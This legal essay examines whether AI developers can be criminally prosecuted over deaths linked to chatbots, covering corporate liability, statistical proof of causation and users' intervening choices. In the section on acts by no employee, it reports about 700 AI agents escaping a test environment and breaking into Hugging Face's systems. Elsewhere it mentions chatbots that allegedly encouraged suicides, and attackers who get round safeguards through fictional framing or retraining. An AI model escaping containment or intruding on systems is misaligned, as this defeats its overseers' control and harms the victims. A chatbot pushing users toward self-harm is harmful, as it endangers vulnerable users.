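BP paid far more over the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 men and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company pleaded guilty in 2013 to 11 counts of felony manslaughter, obstruction of Congress and environmental crimes. The sentence was $4 billion, five years' probation and outside monitors for safety and ethics, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. About $2.4 billion went to restoring the Gulf's environment, so the spill probably accounts for more of the total than the deaths do.

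BP's manslaughter plea is a clear example of respondeat superior. The company admitted that its two senior supervisors on the rig saw clear signs that oil and gas were entering the well and negligently failed to act. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone at headquarters knew. They also used an old federal statute on deaths aboard ships that requires only ordinary negligence, a lower standard than most homicide laws set. They charged the two supervisors as well, but an appeals court held in 2015 that the statute did not cover men in their jobs, and prosecutors dropped the remaining manslaughter charges, so neither man was convicted of the deaths for which BP pleaded guilty.

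None of these cases involved diffuse deaths. Each arose from one event, and nobody doubted who had died in it or what had physically killed them. In the hypothetical case of a chatbot followed by 14,280 suicides instead of 14,000, a judge could not read out the names of the 280 additional people who died. A generous attribution rule does not help, because the prosecutor must identify a death before the rule can settle whether the company is to blame for it. The English Act has the same limit, since the company must have owed the duty "to the deceased".

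### When executives are personally guilty

Prosecutors can charge an executive with homicide only for what that executive did, or failed to do under a legal duty, with the required mental state. Such cases are easiest to bring in a small business. At Greenfeeds, a senior manager was sentenced to 13 years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter, and her husband, a director, to 20 months. The 2007 Act does not apply to individuals, even as accessories, so prosecutors have to charge them separately.

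In a large company, responsibility for a danger usually passes from person to person. Prosecutors in the Camp Fire case discussed charging individuals at PG&E but decided they lacked the evidence. The neglect had built up over decades, and the chief executive who entered the company's plea had joined about six months after the fire. AI companies have high staff turnover and release new models every few months, so a prosecutor might find that the people who ignored a warning had left before the model in question came out.

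American law has one shortcut for convicting executives, the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug distributor that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs, though he took no personal part in the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of the president of a national supermarket chain over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. The offence in both cases was a misdemeanour under federal food and drug law, and Park's fine was $250. The prosecutor had to show only that the officer had the authority to prevent or correct the violation, though an officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

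This would be a powerful tool against the head of an AI company, who plainly has the authority to delay a release, but it does not extend to homicide. As Slabe explains, the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and it presumes that prosecutors must prove fault where the punishment and stigma are severe. Manslaughter carries far more severe punishment and stigma than the dirty-warehouse offence, which brought a $250 fine.

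The doctrine could still matter if legislators made breaches of AI safety rules a crime. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg producers whose company had shipped eggs contaminated with salmonella. The outbreak caused about 2,000 reported illnesses and perhaps 56,000 in all. Prosecutors did not have to trace any illness to any egg, because the crime was shipping the eggs. A chief executive could be convicted this way of breaking a safety rule without any finding that he killed anyone.

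### When no employee did the harmful act

All these rules require a human being whose conduct the prosecutor can attribute to the company, and an AI system is not an employee or a senior manager. Slabe gives an example from July 2026, when about 700 agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely fits, because an AI system is not a legal person.

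This problem affects homicide less than hacking, because a prosecutor can base a homicide charge on a person's decision to release a chatbot or to run agents with weak safeguards. If agents like these had disabled a hospital's computers and patients had died, the question would be whether someone at the company was reckless or grossly negligent in running the test. The gap appears when everyone behaved reasonably and the system still killed someone, or when each person was slightly careless and nobody grossly so. Just Security adds that unpredictable systems arguably shield their makers, because a person cannot consciously disregard a danger she had no reason to expect.

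Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks companies will exploit this. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he warned that they would become increasingly immune from liability as they moved work from employees to algorithms. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) argues that the reasons for holding companies responsible for their employees also apply to their software, because a company controls both, benefits from their work and is best placed to correct them.

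*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes a test for when a company is liable for harm caused by an algorithm. A company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes harm, the company should be liable as though a human employee had done the same thing. Courts would not need to recognise AI as a legal person, and prosecutors could use respondeat superior as it stands.

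Whether a frontier developer counts as the employer under this test would depend on the product. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would easily qualify, because it can change or withdraw the chatbot at any time and collects the subscription fees. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up most of its control, and the business that runs the copy looks more like the employer. When a hospital builds a medical assistant on a developer's model, both have some control and both benefit. Diamantis's test might make both employers, which would be awkward in a criminal case, where a jury has to decide each defendant's guilt separately.

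The hardest objection to a homicide case concerns the mental state. Respondeat superior attributes an employee's guilt to the company, but an algorithm has no guilt to attribute. Diamantis would let courts infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe replies that a pattern may be difficult to prove, because investigating how these systems behave is complex and expensive. Inference also seems better suited to some crimes than to others. A lending program that rejects applicants from one ethnic group month after month looks like intentional discrimination. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million also shows a pattern, but a careful company with an imperfect product would produce the same one.

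Slabe's other complaint is that the company's precautions would be irrelevant to its guilt. That is already true of American companies and their human employees, so the complaint is an objection to respondeat superior itself, but it has more force with AI. A company can screen job applicants and dismiss a dangerous employee, who will usually have harmed few people by then. One model talks to millions of people at once, and nobody yet knows how to train one that never makes a fatal mistake. If every such mistake could be the company's crime, even the most careful developer would probably be guilty of a crime. Slabe would prefer an offence of failing to prevent harm, with reasonable precautions as a defence.

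Diamantis himself has doubts about this family of ideas. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), he concluded that most available models for holding companies responsible for their algorithms fail to meet his criteria, which include good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and encouragement for explainable software.

Mukherjee and Chang would still look for blame in people, but would treat a system's design as evidence about those who built it. The goals it pursued would bear on their intent, its ability to predict consequences on their foresight, and its safety features on the care they took. This is more modest than Diamantis's proposal and fits homicide better, because the jury would still have to find a culpable person. If no person was culpable, the company would not be guilty either.

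## Can statistics prove that a company caused a death?

Even if a prosecutor can prove that a manager at an AI company was reckless and that the company is legally responsible for his conduct, a homicide charge still requires a death that the recklessness caused. Statistics can show with great confidence that a product killed people, but they are much worse at showing that it killed a particular person, which is what criminal courts have nearly always required. Courts in Germany and Spain have accepted largely statistical proof of causation, but the illnesses in those cases were almost unknown until the product went on sale, whereas suicide was common long before chatbots.

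### The but-for test and the looser rule

The leading modern case on but-for causation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in 2010 after a binge of marijuana, stolen oxycodone and finally heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law imposes at least 20 years in prison on a dealer when death "results from" the drug he sold. Two experts testified that the heroin had combined with other drugs to stop Banka's breathing. Neither could say that he would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been "very less likely". The trial judge told the jurors that a contributing cause was enough, and they convicted Burrage.

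The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia explained the rule with a baseball example. If a team wins 1–0, the victory results from its one home run, but if it wins 5–2, nobody would say that the victory resulted from a home run in the first inning. A small contribution can still be a but-for cause. Someone who poisons a man already weakened by several diseases has caused his death if the man would otherwise have lived.

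The government wanted a test under which the heroin only had to be part of a mixture that killed. Scalia asked whether it would be enough for the drug to make death 50 percent more likely, or 15 percent, or 5 percent. "Who knows," he wrote. He thought such uncertainty was incompatible with proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the hypothetical chatbot case, where 14,280 users kill themselves instead of 14,000, the chatbot makes suicide 2 percent more likely.

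*Burrage* interpreted a federal drug law, so it does not bind state courts in homicide cases. The opinion cites courts in Washington, California, Michigan and Massachusetts that accept a "substantial" or "contributing" factor as a cause, and five states whose criminal codes have a special rule for concurrent causes. *When Cause-in-Fact Is, in Fact, Not the Solution* (Weinstein, 2019) argues that the decision failed to narrow even the drug law's reach.

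A prosecutor can sometimes argue instead that the defendant hastened the death. Arkush and Braman cite a Georgia case in which the defendant threw a drunken victim off a bridge into a river. The state's highest court held that the jury could convict if this "materially contributed" to the death or "materially accelerated" it. They also quote *People v. Phillips*, a 1966 California case that held that murder "is never more than the shortening of life". Phillips was a chiropractor who persuaded the parents of an eight-year-old girl with eye cancer to cancel her surgery and pay him to treat her. The court reversed his murder conviction because of a faulty instruction on felony murder, but it readily accepted that he could have caused the death of a gravely ill child. A chatbot that talks a patient out of treatment would raise much the same issue.

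The looser rule gives prosecutors limited help with diffuse deaths. It lowers the share that the defendant's conduct must have had in a death, but the prosecutor must still show that it had some share in the particular death. Nobody doubted that Burrage's heroin was in Banka's body and was slowing his breathing. For most of the 14,280 suicides, nobody would know whether the chatbot had affected the person at all. Showing that the chatbot raised every user's risk would not be enough, because conduct can raise a person's risk of death without contributing to that person's death. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a park endangers everyone there, but he does not contribute to the death of a visitor who is shot with a different gun.

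The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Sanchez* (2001) looks more promising, because the prosecutor could not say who had fired the fatal shot. Julio Cesar Sanchez and Ramon Gonzalez, a member of a rival gang, shot at each other, and a single stray bullet killed a bystander, Reynaldo Estrada. Police never recovered the guns the two men said they had used, and the bullet's path was consistent with either of them having fired it. A jury convicted both of first-degree murder. The court upheld Sanchez's conviction because, whoever fired the bullet, his part in the gun battle made him a "substantial concurrent" cause of the death.

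Justice Kennard explained in her concurring opinion that the uncertainty did not matter because Sanchez was guilty whichever of the two men fired the fatal bullet. He had either killed Estrada himself or induced Gonzalez to do it. The same court later upheld two defendants' murder convictions in *People v. Carney* (2023), although the evidence showed that someone else had fired the fatal shot.

Kennard's method gives the wrong answer when a prosecutor charges the company over one particular chatbot user's suicide. The chatbot either played a part in that suicide or did not, and if it did not, the company is innocent of that death. The method works much better on the whole group, because about 280 people are dead who would otherwise have lived, whichever users they were. But *Sanchez* had one known victim, so the court did not have to decide whether someone can be guilty of killing a person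 nobody can identify.

### Two percent

In epidemiology, the probability of causation is the chance that an exposure caused a given death. In the hypothetical case, 280 of the 14,280 deaths are extra. If nothing distinguishes them from the others, the chance that any one death is extra is 280 divided by 14,280, or about 2 percent.

The general formula uses the relative risk, which is the death rate among people exposed to something divided by the rate they would have had without it:

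probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

Here the relative risk is 14,280/14,000, or 1.02, and the formula gives 0.02/1.02, again about 2 percent. If the chatbot had doubled the risk, the probability would be 50 percent. If it had tripled the risk, two of every three deaths would be extra, and the probability would be 67 percent.

The civil standard of proof amounts to a better than 50 percent chance, as Minnerop and Otto explain in *Climate Change and Causation* (2020), so a tripled risk could be enough to win damages. Many American judges have therefore looked for a relative risk above 2.0, or more than double the usual risk, in suits over drugs and chemicals. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list kept by a lawyer who defends companies in such suits, includes a ruling in the breast-implant litigation that a relative risk of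 1.24 was too close to 1.0 to deserve serious consideration. Other judges let a claimant with a figure below 2.0 try to rule out other causes of her own injury.

A probability of 67 percent falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law sets no number for that standard, but judges surveyed tend to put it at around 90 percent or higher. By the formula, a probability of 90 percent requires ten times the usual risk, and 95 percent requires twenty times. Heavy smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by roughly that much. If suicides among a chatbot company's users rose to ten times the usual rate, people would very likely notice.

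Although each death has only a 2 percent chance of being due to the chatbot, it is nearly certain that the chatbot caused some of them. If the 14,280 deaths were independent, the chance that it caused none would be less than 1 in 10^120. Any real doubt would be about whether the statisticians got the 14,000 figure right. If they did, the company almost certainly killed people.

Lawyers distrust convictions based on bare statistics, and the usual example comes from the law professor Charles Nesson. In a yard with 25 prisoners, 24 join in killing a guard while one hides, and no witness can tell them apart. Each prisoner is 96 percent likely to be guilty, yet hardly anyone thinks a court should convict one of them on that figure alone, because he may be the one who hid. The chatbot company's case is different because there is only one defendant, so if the estimate is sound, the court does not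 risk convicting the wrong party. The best-known objection to statistical proof is therefore much weaker here, but there is still the problem that homicide law deals with deaths one at a time.

### Deaths that the total hides

The figure of 280 is a net figure, because a chatbot may drive some users to suicide and talk others out of it. If it caused 780 deaths and prevented 500, the total would still be 14,280, but the probability of causation for each death would be 5.5 percent instead of 2. If it caused 500 and prevented 500, the total would be 14,000 and a perfect study would find no effect. If it caused 500 and prevented more than 500, the same study would correctly find that the chatbot saved lives overall, even though 500 people would have died because of it.

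A defendant cannot disprove that it caused a death by showing that it saved other lives. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients can still be guilty of killing the next one. The lives a company saved are relevant to whether it took an unjustifiable risk, which is a question about its mental state.

Annual death counts also miss some deaths that a chatbot hastened. A user who would have killed himself in November, but did so in March because of a conversation, adds nothing to the year's total. His death is still legally a homicide if the rest of the case is proved, because the chatbot hastened it. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in the late 1980s that the formula can seriously understate the probability of causation for this reason. A careful expert would therefore call 2 percent a minimum, assuming that the comparison is fair, but she could not tell from death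 counts how much higher the true figure is.

### What chat logs add

Chat logs can identify a subgroup of users whose deaths the chatbot is more likely to have caused. Suppose the logs show that 300 of the users who died had told the chatbot about a suicide plan and that it had gone along with the plan. If 100 of these users would have died anyway, the probability of causation for each of the 300 is 67 percent, even though the figure for all users is 2 percent. The 100 is hard to estimate. People who describe a suicide plan to a chatbot are in far more danger than other users, whatever it replies, so comparing them with users in general would overstate the chatbot's effect. The fair comparison is with people who described similar plans and got a better answer.

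Unlike a death rate, a chat log can also provide evidence of what caused a particular person's death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family would find it, and ChatGPT urged him not to. If a jury believes that his family would have found the sign and stopped him, that exchange is evidence of but-for causation. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI relies on the same logs, pointing out that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had written about having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

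With chat logs, prosecutors can usually ask whether a chatbot caused a particular person's death, which is hard to answer, instead of which deaths in a population it caused, which can't be answered. If the person chose to die, that choice raises a separate legal problem, so logs are most useful when the user did not want to die. For example, Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, allegedly combined a supplement and a drug on ChatGPT's advice. A prosecutor in his case could argue directly from his question, ChatGPT's answer and the toxicology report.

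### Does a charge have to name its victims?

A prosecutor does not need to name the victim, since American courts have long accepted indictments for killing a person "unknown". Juries have also convicted people of murder when the victim's body was never found. In these cases, though, each charge concerned a particular person, even if her name was unknown.

A prosecutor in a diffuse-death case would have to go further and charge the company with killing at least one of 14,280 named people, without saying which. The Model Penal Code's definition of homicide gives this charge some support, because on the assumed facts the company has plainly caused another person's death.

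The objections are procedural. A defendant is entitled to know the charge well enough to answer it, and without an identified victim the company could not point to other possible causes of the death, such as a user losing his job or stopping his medication. Jurors in most serious cases must agree unanimously on the crime, and twelve jurors who each had a different victim in mind would arguably not have agreed on one. An acquittal would also raise a double jeopardy problem, because it would be unclear which death the company could no longer be tried for.

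These objections do not seem to rule out the methods of proof themselves, and a legislature could probably answer them by creating a new offence. A judge applying existing law would be more likely to dismiss the charge, because American homicide law treats each death as a separate crime.

### How European courts handled mass exposure

European prosecutors have brought several cases in which a product or a factory harmed hundreds or thousands of people. The parties disputed the science at least as much as the law.

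The West German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957 to 1961. Several thousand children in the country were born with severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, after their mothers took it in pregnancy. Grünenthal staff went on trial near Aachen in 1968 on charges that included negligent homicide and bodily injury. The defence argued that nobody had proved how the drug did its damage. In December 1970 the court stopped the trial without a verdict, after the company had agreed to pay 100 million marks to the children, but the court's closing decision accepted that thalidomide had caused the malformations. The judges reasoned that criminal proof requires evidence that convinces the court, not the certainty of natural science. The criminal-law scholar Armin Kaufmann objected that a judge's personal conviction cannot replace a law of nature that scientists have yet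 to establish.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in its leather-spray judgment of 1990. People who had used a spray for shoes and leather developed breathing trouble, and some had fluid on the lungs. The managers met in 1981, decided against a recall, and kept selling the spray while more customers fell ill. Toxicologists never identified the substance responsible. The court still largely upheld the managers' convictions, which were for causing bodily injury and not for homicide. It held that it was enough to show that something in the spray had caused the harm and to rule out other explanations.

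In the Spanish toxic-oil case of 1981, traders sold rapeseed oil that had been treated for industrial use as cheap cooking oil. About 20,000 people fell ill with a previously unknown disease, and more than 300 died. Scientists could not identify the poison or reproduce the disease in animals, but the epidemiological evidence was very strong. The British epidemiologist Richard Doll, who had helped to link smoking with lung cancer, told the court that the oil was the cause. The trial court convicted several traders in 1989. Spain's Supreme Court upheld convictions in 1992 and lengthened some sentences. It held that judges can accept a causal link without knowing the mechanism if enough similar cases show the same result and the judges can exclude other causes.

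These courts did not require prosecutors to explain how the product worked, but prosecutors could still identify the victims because hardly anyone got the disease without the exposure. When the background rate is close to zero, the relative risk is very high, and the formula puts the probability of causation near 100 percent for every patient. Suicide, by contrast, has a background rate of 14,000.

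Asbestos is a harder case. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, is rare in people who have not breathed asbestos, so the cause is seldom in doubt. The difficulty is proving whose asbestos caused it, and when. English civil courts faced this problem when workers had breathed asbestos under several employers. Minnerop and Otto describe the courts' solution, the *Fairchild* exception, which lets a worker recover damages from an employer who increased his risk without proving that this employer's asbestos caused the disease. Parliament later made each such employer liable for all the damages. The courts had not extended the exception to other kinds of case when Minnerop and Otto wrote, and it has never applied to crime.

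Italian prosecutors have spent two decades trying to convict Stephan Schmidheiny, the Swiss industrialist who ran the asbestos-cement company Eternit from 1975 until its plant at Casale Monferrato closed in 1986. In the first case they charged him with causing an environmental disaster, so they did not have to prove each death. He received an 18-year sentence, but the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, annulled it in 2014 because the statute of limitations had expired. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the court thought the lower courts had confused a lasting crime with the lasting effects of a crime.

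The second case, known as Eternit bis, charges him with killing 392 people. Most of them never worked at the plant. A former deputy mayor quoted in La Provincia Pavese's *Eternit Bis, doccia fredda della Cassazione sulle vittime dell'amianto di Casale Monferrato* counts 330 residents and 62 former workers. Prosecutors wanted a murder conviction, but the courts have treated the deaths as manslaughter. The trial court in Novara had to examine each death individually. Its judgment runs to 1,120 pages, and *La sentenza Eternit* (Legato, 2023) describes how hundreds of them follow the same pattern, listing each victim's personal details, housing history and work history.

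| Stage | Result | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | Homicide | 392 |
| Novara, June 2023 | 12 years; acquitted on 46 deaths, 199 time-barred | 147 |
| Turin, April 2025 | 9 years and 6 months | 91 |
| Court of Cassation, November 2026 | Conviction annulled; 25 more deaths time-barred | 66 to be tried again |

Most of the fall is due to delay. The limitation period runs from each victim's death, and the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, a campaign group, puts it at 15 years, so every postponement removes some deaths from the case. One postponement, unrelated to the science, came early in 2026, when the Court of Cassation quashed the Turin judgment because nobody had translated it into German for the defendant, according to Swissinfo's *Italian court quashes Swiss industrialist asbestos jail term*.

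In the latest ruling, on 10 November 2026, Italy's Court of Cassation refused the prosecutors' request to confirm Stephan Schmidheiny's sentence and ordered a new appeal over the remaining 66 deaths, according to Il Post's *La Cassazione ha disposto un nuovo appello per l'industriale svizzero Stephan Schmidheiny* (2026). The court had not yet published its reasons. The president of the victims' families' association said that the causal link would have to be argued again, and lawyers for the local councils expected the reasons to identify errors of method in the Turin judgment.

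Causation is probably hard to prove partly because the plant had been making asbestos cement for more than sixty years before Schmidheiny took charge. A resident who breathed its dust in 1960 and again in 1980 may have had a fatal dose before Schmidheiny arrived. Prosecutors can answer that the later dust hastened the disease, but scientists disagree about how far it does. In its *Franzese* ruling of 2002, the Court of Cassation held that judges cannot infer causation in one person's case from a statistical probability alone, and must also exclude other explanations using evidence about that person. In its *Cozzini* ruling of 2010, the court applied this to asbestos and required proof that later exposure had hastened the individual worker's disease.

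Even a prosecution over a single well-documented death can fail. In a separate case over Giulio Testore, a worker at Eternit's Cavagnolo plant who died of asbestosis, the Court of Cassation annulled Schmidheiny's conviction for the second time in March 2025. Il Piccolo's *Eternit, la Cassazione annulla di nuovo la condanna per il caso Cavagnolo* (2025) reported that the case was expected to run out of time the following month.

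A prosecutor of chatbot deaths would have a weaker case than the Italian asbestos prosecutors on almost every point. Asbestos leaves traces in the lungs and is the dominant cause of mesothelioma, whereas suicide has many causes, and most people who die by it have several at once.

### Does using a chatbot change the risk of suicide?

The figure of 280 extra deaths is hypothetical, and the research from 2025 and 2026 is far from providing a real one. The main studies measured loneliness, depression or what users wrote, not deaths.

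OpenAI published the largest figure in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. Any service with so many users would be expected to have many suicidal people among them, and the estimate does not measure whether they leave the conversation in more danger or less.

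Two studies link heavy AI use with poor mental health. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) reports a survey of about 21,000 people, in which those who used AI every day had roughly 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether chatbots make people depressed or depressed people turn to chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants decided how long to talk, and there was no group without a chatbot, so the experiment does not settle whether heavy use causes these problems or results from them.

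There is also evidence that chatbots can help users. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Depression symptoms fell by about half among people who used it, much more than among those on the waiting list. Therabot is a poor stand-in for a general chatbot, though, because clinical staff watched the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed to be in danger.

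Psychiatric records are more directly relevant. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, including a handful of cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found almost as many patients who had used chatbots constructively. Such notes include only what patients mentioned and clinicians chose to write down, and they provide no comparison group.

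The national figures rule out a very large effect. If a fifth of Americans used chatbots and this tripled their suicide risk, suicides would rise by 40 percent. The American suicide rate fell slightly in 2024, while chatbot use was growing fast. So ordinary use is very unlikely to raise the risk enough for a civil court to find that a chatbot probably caused a given death. Chatbots could still have a much larger effect on a small group of vulnerable users, or a small effect on everyone.

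A small effect would be almost impossible to detect. The 280 deaths would be about 0.6 percent of annual American suicides. The total changed by more than that before ChatGPT existed, falling by about 3 percent in 2020 and rising by nearly 5 percent in 2021. A randomised trial with a good chance of detecting a 2 percent rise would need roughly 280 million people in each group, followed for a year. Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could compare two versions of a chatbot on anything like that scale, and it would have to match its accounts to death records to count the suicides in each group.

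## Is the developer responsible when a user does the killing?

In most of the deaths that families and prosecutors have linked to chatbots, the user killed someone else or died by suicide. A developer's lawyers will argue that the user's choice, not the company's product, caused the death. The strength of that argument depends partly on the charge. If prosecutors charge the developer with committing a reckless killing itself, they must show that the user's act did not break the chain of causation. If they charge it as the user's accomplice, they can largely avoid that question, but they must prove that someone at the company meant to help the user commit the crime.

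### When another person's act breaks the chain

A gunman shoots at a man and misses. The man runs away, and twenty blocks later a piano falls from a hoist and kills him. He would not have been there but for the shot, yet everyone agrees that the gunman is guilty of attempted murder at most, as Robinson explains in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause* (2015). A homicide conviction requires proximate cause, and the shot was not the proximate cause of this death.

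Causation is harder to establish when a human decision comes between the developer's conduct and the death. In *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the traditional common-law rule that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone else breaks the chain of causation. English courts apply this rule strictly. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the defendant had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction because an informed adult had chosen to inject the drug. A supplier's ability to foresee the danger made no difference.

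American courts rely more on foreseeability. If the defendant could reasonably have expected the other person's act, that act often does not break the chain of causation, although judges are reluctant to hold anyone responsible for someone else's intentional crime. In 2021 Ethan Crumbley, aged 15, shot and killed four students at his Michigan high school. His parents had bought him the gun, and on the morning of the attack they left him at school after staff showed them his drawing of a shooting. A Michigan appeals court ruled that jurors could find the attack foreseeable, and in 2024 separate juries convicted each parent of involuntary manslaughter.

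The Model Penal Code's looser test, whether a death was "too remote or accidental", does not mention other people's choices. Robinson notes that most states rejected the provision, but some states that use a version of it have added a reference to those choices. New Jersey's statute (Justia, *Causal relationship between conduct and result*) also excludes a result that is too "dependent on another's volitional act", and the Hawaii Revised Statutes use similar wording.

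This wording protects a developer less than it seems to. Under the Code, a court considers remoteness only if the death falls outside the risk that the defendant knew or should have known about. Guam's version, in PolicyRisk's *Causation Established and Defined*, states that this risk can extend "to the conduct of another". So if a company knew that its chatbot might help a user to kill, and a user then killed someone with its help, a court could treat the death as within the risk without considering how freely the user had acted.

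Robinson thinks the drafters of the Code were wrong to treat proximate cause as a matter of the defendant's state of mind. In his view, it concerns the strength of the connection between the conduct and the death. He would ask in every case whether the death was too remote, and he suggests also asking whether it was "too dependent upon another's volitional act". This disagreement could decide a case against an AI company. Under the Code, a company that has carefully documented how its model might help a killer has weakened its argument about causation. Under Robinson's version, it could admit that it foresaw such killings and still argue that they depended too much on the killers' own choices.

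### When the user takes his own life

The Model Penal Code allows a homicide charge over a suicide only against a person who purposely causes it "by force, duress or deception", so it would not cover a company that was merely careless. Aiding or soliciting a suicide is a separate crime under the Code, and it also requires purpose. Prosecutors have more latitude in states that kept the older common law of manslaughter, such as Massachusetts, where the leading case was decided.

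Conrad Roy was 18 when he died in his truck in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17. They had met two years earlier and seldom saw each other, but they talked constantly by text and phone, often about his wish to die. At first she urged him to get professional help. In the last weeks she helped him plan his death and scolded him for putting it off. Roy had attempted suicide several times before, and each time he had stopped or sought rescue. On the night he died, he became frightened and got out of the truck as it filled with poisonous gas. Carter, on the phone with him, told him to get back in.

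A judge sitting without a jury convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter, and the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). The trial judge found that Carter's messages between 30 June and 12 July were reckless but did not cause the death. During that time Roy had researched the method, obtained the equipment and chosen the place himself. He broke this "chain of self-causation" when he left the truck. The judge found that Carter overpowered his will by ordering him back, so his return was no longer his own free act. She then listened to him dying without calling for help or telling him to get out, and the judge held that this failure was also a reckless cause of death.

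The appeals court thought Carter had obviously been reckless and said the difficult issue was causation. On the trial judge's findings, the legal cause of the suicidal teenager's death was a single instruction Carter gave after he had changed his mind, not the nearly two weeks of pressure she had put on him.

A prosecutor who relied on *Carter* against a chatbot company would therefore look for a conversation from the final minutes, in which the user hesitated and the chatbot pushed him on. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which collects reported cases, includes a 14-year-old in Florida whom a Character.AI chatbot encouraged to "come home" in his last moments. But the phrase is ambiguous, and the summary does not suggest that he had decided to live before he read it. The paper also lists a Belgian father who killed himself after six weeks of conversation with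 a chatbot called Eliza, but those conversations are more like Carter's texts than her phone call.

In one respect a chatbot case would be easier to prove than Carter's, because the company usually has the whole conversation. Nobody recorded Carter's calls with Roy, and the prosecution knew what she had told him mainly because she described it to a friend two months later. Nothing in the court's reasoning suggests that only a human being can overpower someone's will. The court stressed that Roy was young and mentally ill, and that Carter was his closest confidant and perhaps his only one. Some isolated users might describe a chatbot as their closest or only confidant.

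The mental state would be much harder to prove than in Carter's case. Carter knew Roy's history and his fears, and she knew what was happening in the truck when she gave the order. When a chatbot produces such a message, usually nobody at the company is reading. A prosecutor would have to charge someone over a decision about the chatbot's design or release, which that person may have made months earlier without having heard of the user. Massachusetts law makes the proof slightly easier, because a defendant can be reckless if an ordinary person in the same position would have realised how serious the danger was. But jurors would still have to find that an ordinary engineer or manager would have foreseen deaths of this kind.

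Carter's failure to help may be the more useful precedent. Massachusetts imposes a duty to act on someone who has created a danger to life. If a company's software detected that a user was attempting suicide after its chatbot had encouraged it, and the company had designed the system to do nothing, a prosecutor could compare that with Carter's silence on the phone.

*Carter* would be of little use to prosecutors for diffuse deaths. In the hypothetical with 280 extra suicides, the prosecutor would have to show that the chatbot overcame a particular user's will, and the death rate would not show that. A chatbot could easily raise the suicide rate through weeks of gloomy agreement without giving an order like Carter's.

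The argument about free choice is much weaker when the user did not want to die. Sam Nelson, the Texas teenager, allegedly combined a supplement and a drug after ChatGPT told him it was safe. He chose to take them, but his choice was not informed, and if the allegation is true, his mistake came from the chatbot. Even the strict English rule applies only to informed decisions.

### When the user attacks someone else

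A planned shooting is the standard example of a free and deliberate act, so under the English test a developer would almost certainly escape liability for a killing like those at Florida State University. In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (2026), the criminal defence lawyer Laura Sheppard expects that American developers could contest proximate cause too.

Prosecutors would do better with the reasoning in the Crumbley case, but the parents there knew their son and had seen his drawing a few hours before the shooting. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI read the Florida gunman's conversations in time, so the prosecutor would have to rely on the company's general awareness that some user would ask for this sort of help. Whether that is enough depends on how the jury describes the risk. The Florida shooting falls within the general risk that a user planning violence may get practical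 advice, but the company did not know that this student was about to attack his university.

An attacker who defeats a model's safeguards puts a second deliberate act between the company and the death. He might disguise his request as fiction, or download a model and retrain it until it stops refusing. The company can argue that it took precautions and he deliberately got around them. But it would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because developers routinely test whether people can get around their safeguards and often find that they can. Under the Model Penal Code, a prosecutor could use those test results to show that the attack was within the known risk.

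The company's better defence would then be that it was not reckless, because it built and tested safeguards as a careful company would. That defence is weaker for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download after learning that users can cheaply remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw the copies or see what people do with them.

### Did the company mean to help?

Accomplice liability avoids much of this because it punishes people for helping with crimes that others freely commit. Florida is considering using its law on "principals" against OpenAI, and that law applies whether the crime is carried out or only attempted, according to The Capitolist's *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting* (2026). The prosecutor does not have to prove that the shooting would have failed without the help.

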